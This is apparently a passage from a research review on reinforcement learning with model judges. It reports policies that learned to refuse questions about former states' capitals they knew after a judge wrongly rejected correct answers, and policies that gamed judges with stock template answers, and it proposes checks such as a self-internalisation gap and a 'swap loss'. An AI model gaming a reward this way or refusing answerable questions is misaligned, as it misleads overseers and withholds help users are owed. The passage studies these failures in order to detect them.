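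At that setting, one judge based on Qwen3.5-9B rejected many correct answers about former states. It gave "Rome" a 96% probability of being the capital of the Roman Republic, but it accepted only answers above 98%. Among its 750 training questions, Llama correctly answered 12 about capitals of former states, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Llama refused to answer 98% of new questions about such capitals, all of which it had answered correctly before. It still named the capitals of present-day countries. With the phrase "I don't know" blocked, Llama correctly named 94% of the capitals it had refused to give, so training had not erased this knowledge.

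To test whether those 12 verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance copied a judge's decisions at a more lenient setting and changed only the 12 by hand. Llama refused 5% of new questions about former states when it was rewarded for all 12 answers, and 90% when it was rewarded for none. Its overall refusal rate stayed between 6% and 8%, so a developer who watched only that rate would have missed the problem.

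A majority vote of five judges, set to the same 35%, rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers. The two policies trained on its verdicts refused 85% and 95% of the capitals they had known. The judges' mistakes overlapped heavily. When one of four judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases. A more lenient jury would have rejected only two to four of the 12 answers, but the researchers did not train a policy with it.

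Three other sources of reward avoided most of the damage. The policies refused none of the capitals when the judge was the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, or when a small judge could see the reference answer. The third source used no judge. Instead, Yue and Vance drew 32 answers to each question from the untrained policy before training. If at least 20 agreed, that answer became the key, and otherwise only "I don't know" earned a reward. Policies trained this way refused 9% and 11% of the capitals and did almost as well overall as policies trained with the real answer key.

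This vote resembles the agreement reward under which Joarder and colleagues' policy collapsed. That policy could raise its reward by making its current answers agree, but Yue and Vance fixed the votes before training began. Their method needs short answers that a program can match, so it wouldn't work for descriptions of the footbridge report, which rarely repeat each other word for word.

#### Why templates carry over to new inputs

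Refusing a category is a different fault from overrating a template, but the same experiments show which of a judge's errors affect answers to new questions. When judges rewarded some wrong answers to individual questions, the policies memorised those answers, but only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. The form of an answer carried over much better. When a grader rewarded wrong answers for being long, the policies wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs.

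The most extreme case was a smaller policy trained without a KL penalty. In one of three runs, it answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, which its judge rewarded. This fits the earlier inference that a policy that finds a template for one input will soon use it for others. The fairly strong KL penalty in the main runs (beta of 0.2) may have helped prevent this kind of collapse, but those runs also used larger policies.

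### Checks outside the reward

Whichever judge is used, a developer needs some measure that training doesn't optimise. Every 20 steps in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the policy answers a set of questions unlike those in training. The training judge and a stronger judge from another model family both grade the answers. The researchers track the gap between the two scores and the share of criteria that only the training judge accepts. They also track the full reward on ordinary training questions, because a remedy could reduce hacking merely by slowing all learning.

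LinkedIn's independent judge played a similar role in the job-search experiments. Such a judge catches only the training judge's errors that it doesn't share, so this check would have missed the refusals that misled both of Liu and colleagues' judges.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no second judge, the *self-internalisation gap*. They put the rubric in the policy's own prompt, sample answers, and compare how probable the policy finds those answers with and without the rubric:

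gap = log p(answer | question) − log p(answer | question and rubric)

The gap, averaged over tokens and answers, is normally negative. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would write if it saw it. In all four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the weak judge, the gap gave a useful signal to stop training when the training reward did not.

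A template could make this measure misleading. If a policy wrote the same stock sentence with and without the rubric, the gap would be zero, which would look like complete success. Mahmoud and colleagues checked that answers written with the rubric in view stayed good throughout the weak-judge runs, and a developer using the measure would have to make the same check.

#### Swapping the source

The definition of a template suggests a more direct check for collapse. Score each answer against its own source, then score the same answer against another document's source:

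swap loss = score with its own source − score with another source

The scores in this table are invented. The second source is the school budget.

| Answer to the footbridge report | Own source | School budget | Swap loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague praise | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Accurate sentence about the closure | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| False sentence about the bridge | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Stock frame with the bridge's name inserted | 7 | 4 | 3 |
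| The report's opening line, copied | 8 | 1 | 7 |

A template should lose little in the swap, because it fits the school budget about as well as the footbridge report. This is an inference from what a template is, and no published experiment appears to have tested the swap as a warning of collapse. The nearest support comes from Kenton and colleagues, who found that reward gains under a judge carried over to new problems better than gains from training on correct answers. They suggest that a judge's exploitable errors may vary less from question to question than mathematical skills do. If so, an answer that relies on such an error should keep its score when the source changes.

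The mutual-information measure in *RAGEN-2* uses the policy's probabilities to make a similar comparison. The swap uses a judge's scores instead, so it also works on a model whose probabilities the developer can't see. The swap needs a judge that is shown the source, but this doesn't have to be the judge that supplies the reward.

To run the check, a developer could pair each of 200 documents with another and keep the pairs fixed throughout training. If swap losses vary between answers with a standard deviation of 2 points, the average over 200 answers has a standard error of about 0.14, so a fall of half a point would stand out. This takes 400 judge calls per checkpoint. The developer should also run the swap on descriptions written by people. If those lose little as well, the judge is ignoring the source, and the developer can't learn anything about the policy from a low swap loss.

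The choice of the second document matters too. Almost any answer that mentions a bridge will lose points when judged against the school budget. Judging it against a report on a different bridge would show whether it contains anything specific to this one.

Adding the swap loss to the reward would reward the policy for inserting names that occur in only one document. Bauer and colleagues' rubric already included a swap test, without significant gains. Even as a separate check, the swap would pass copied text and refusals that cite a rule invented for the document, so someone still has to read a sample of the answers.
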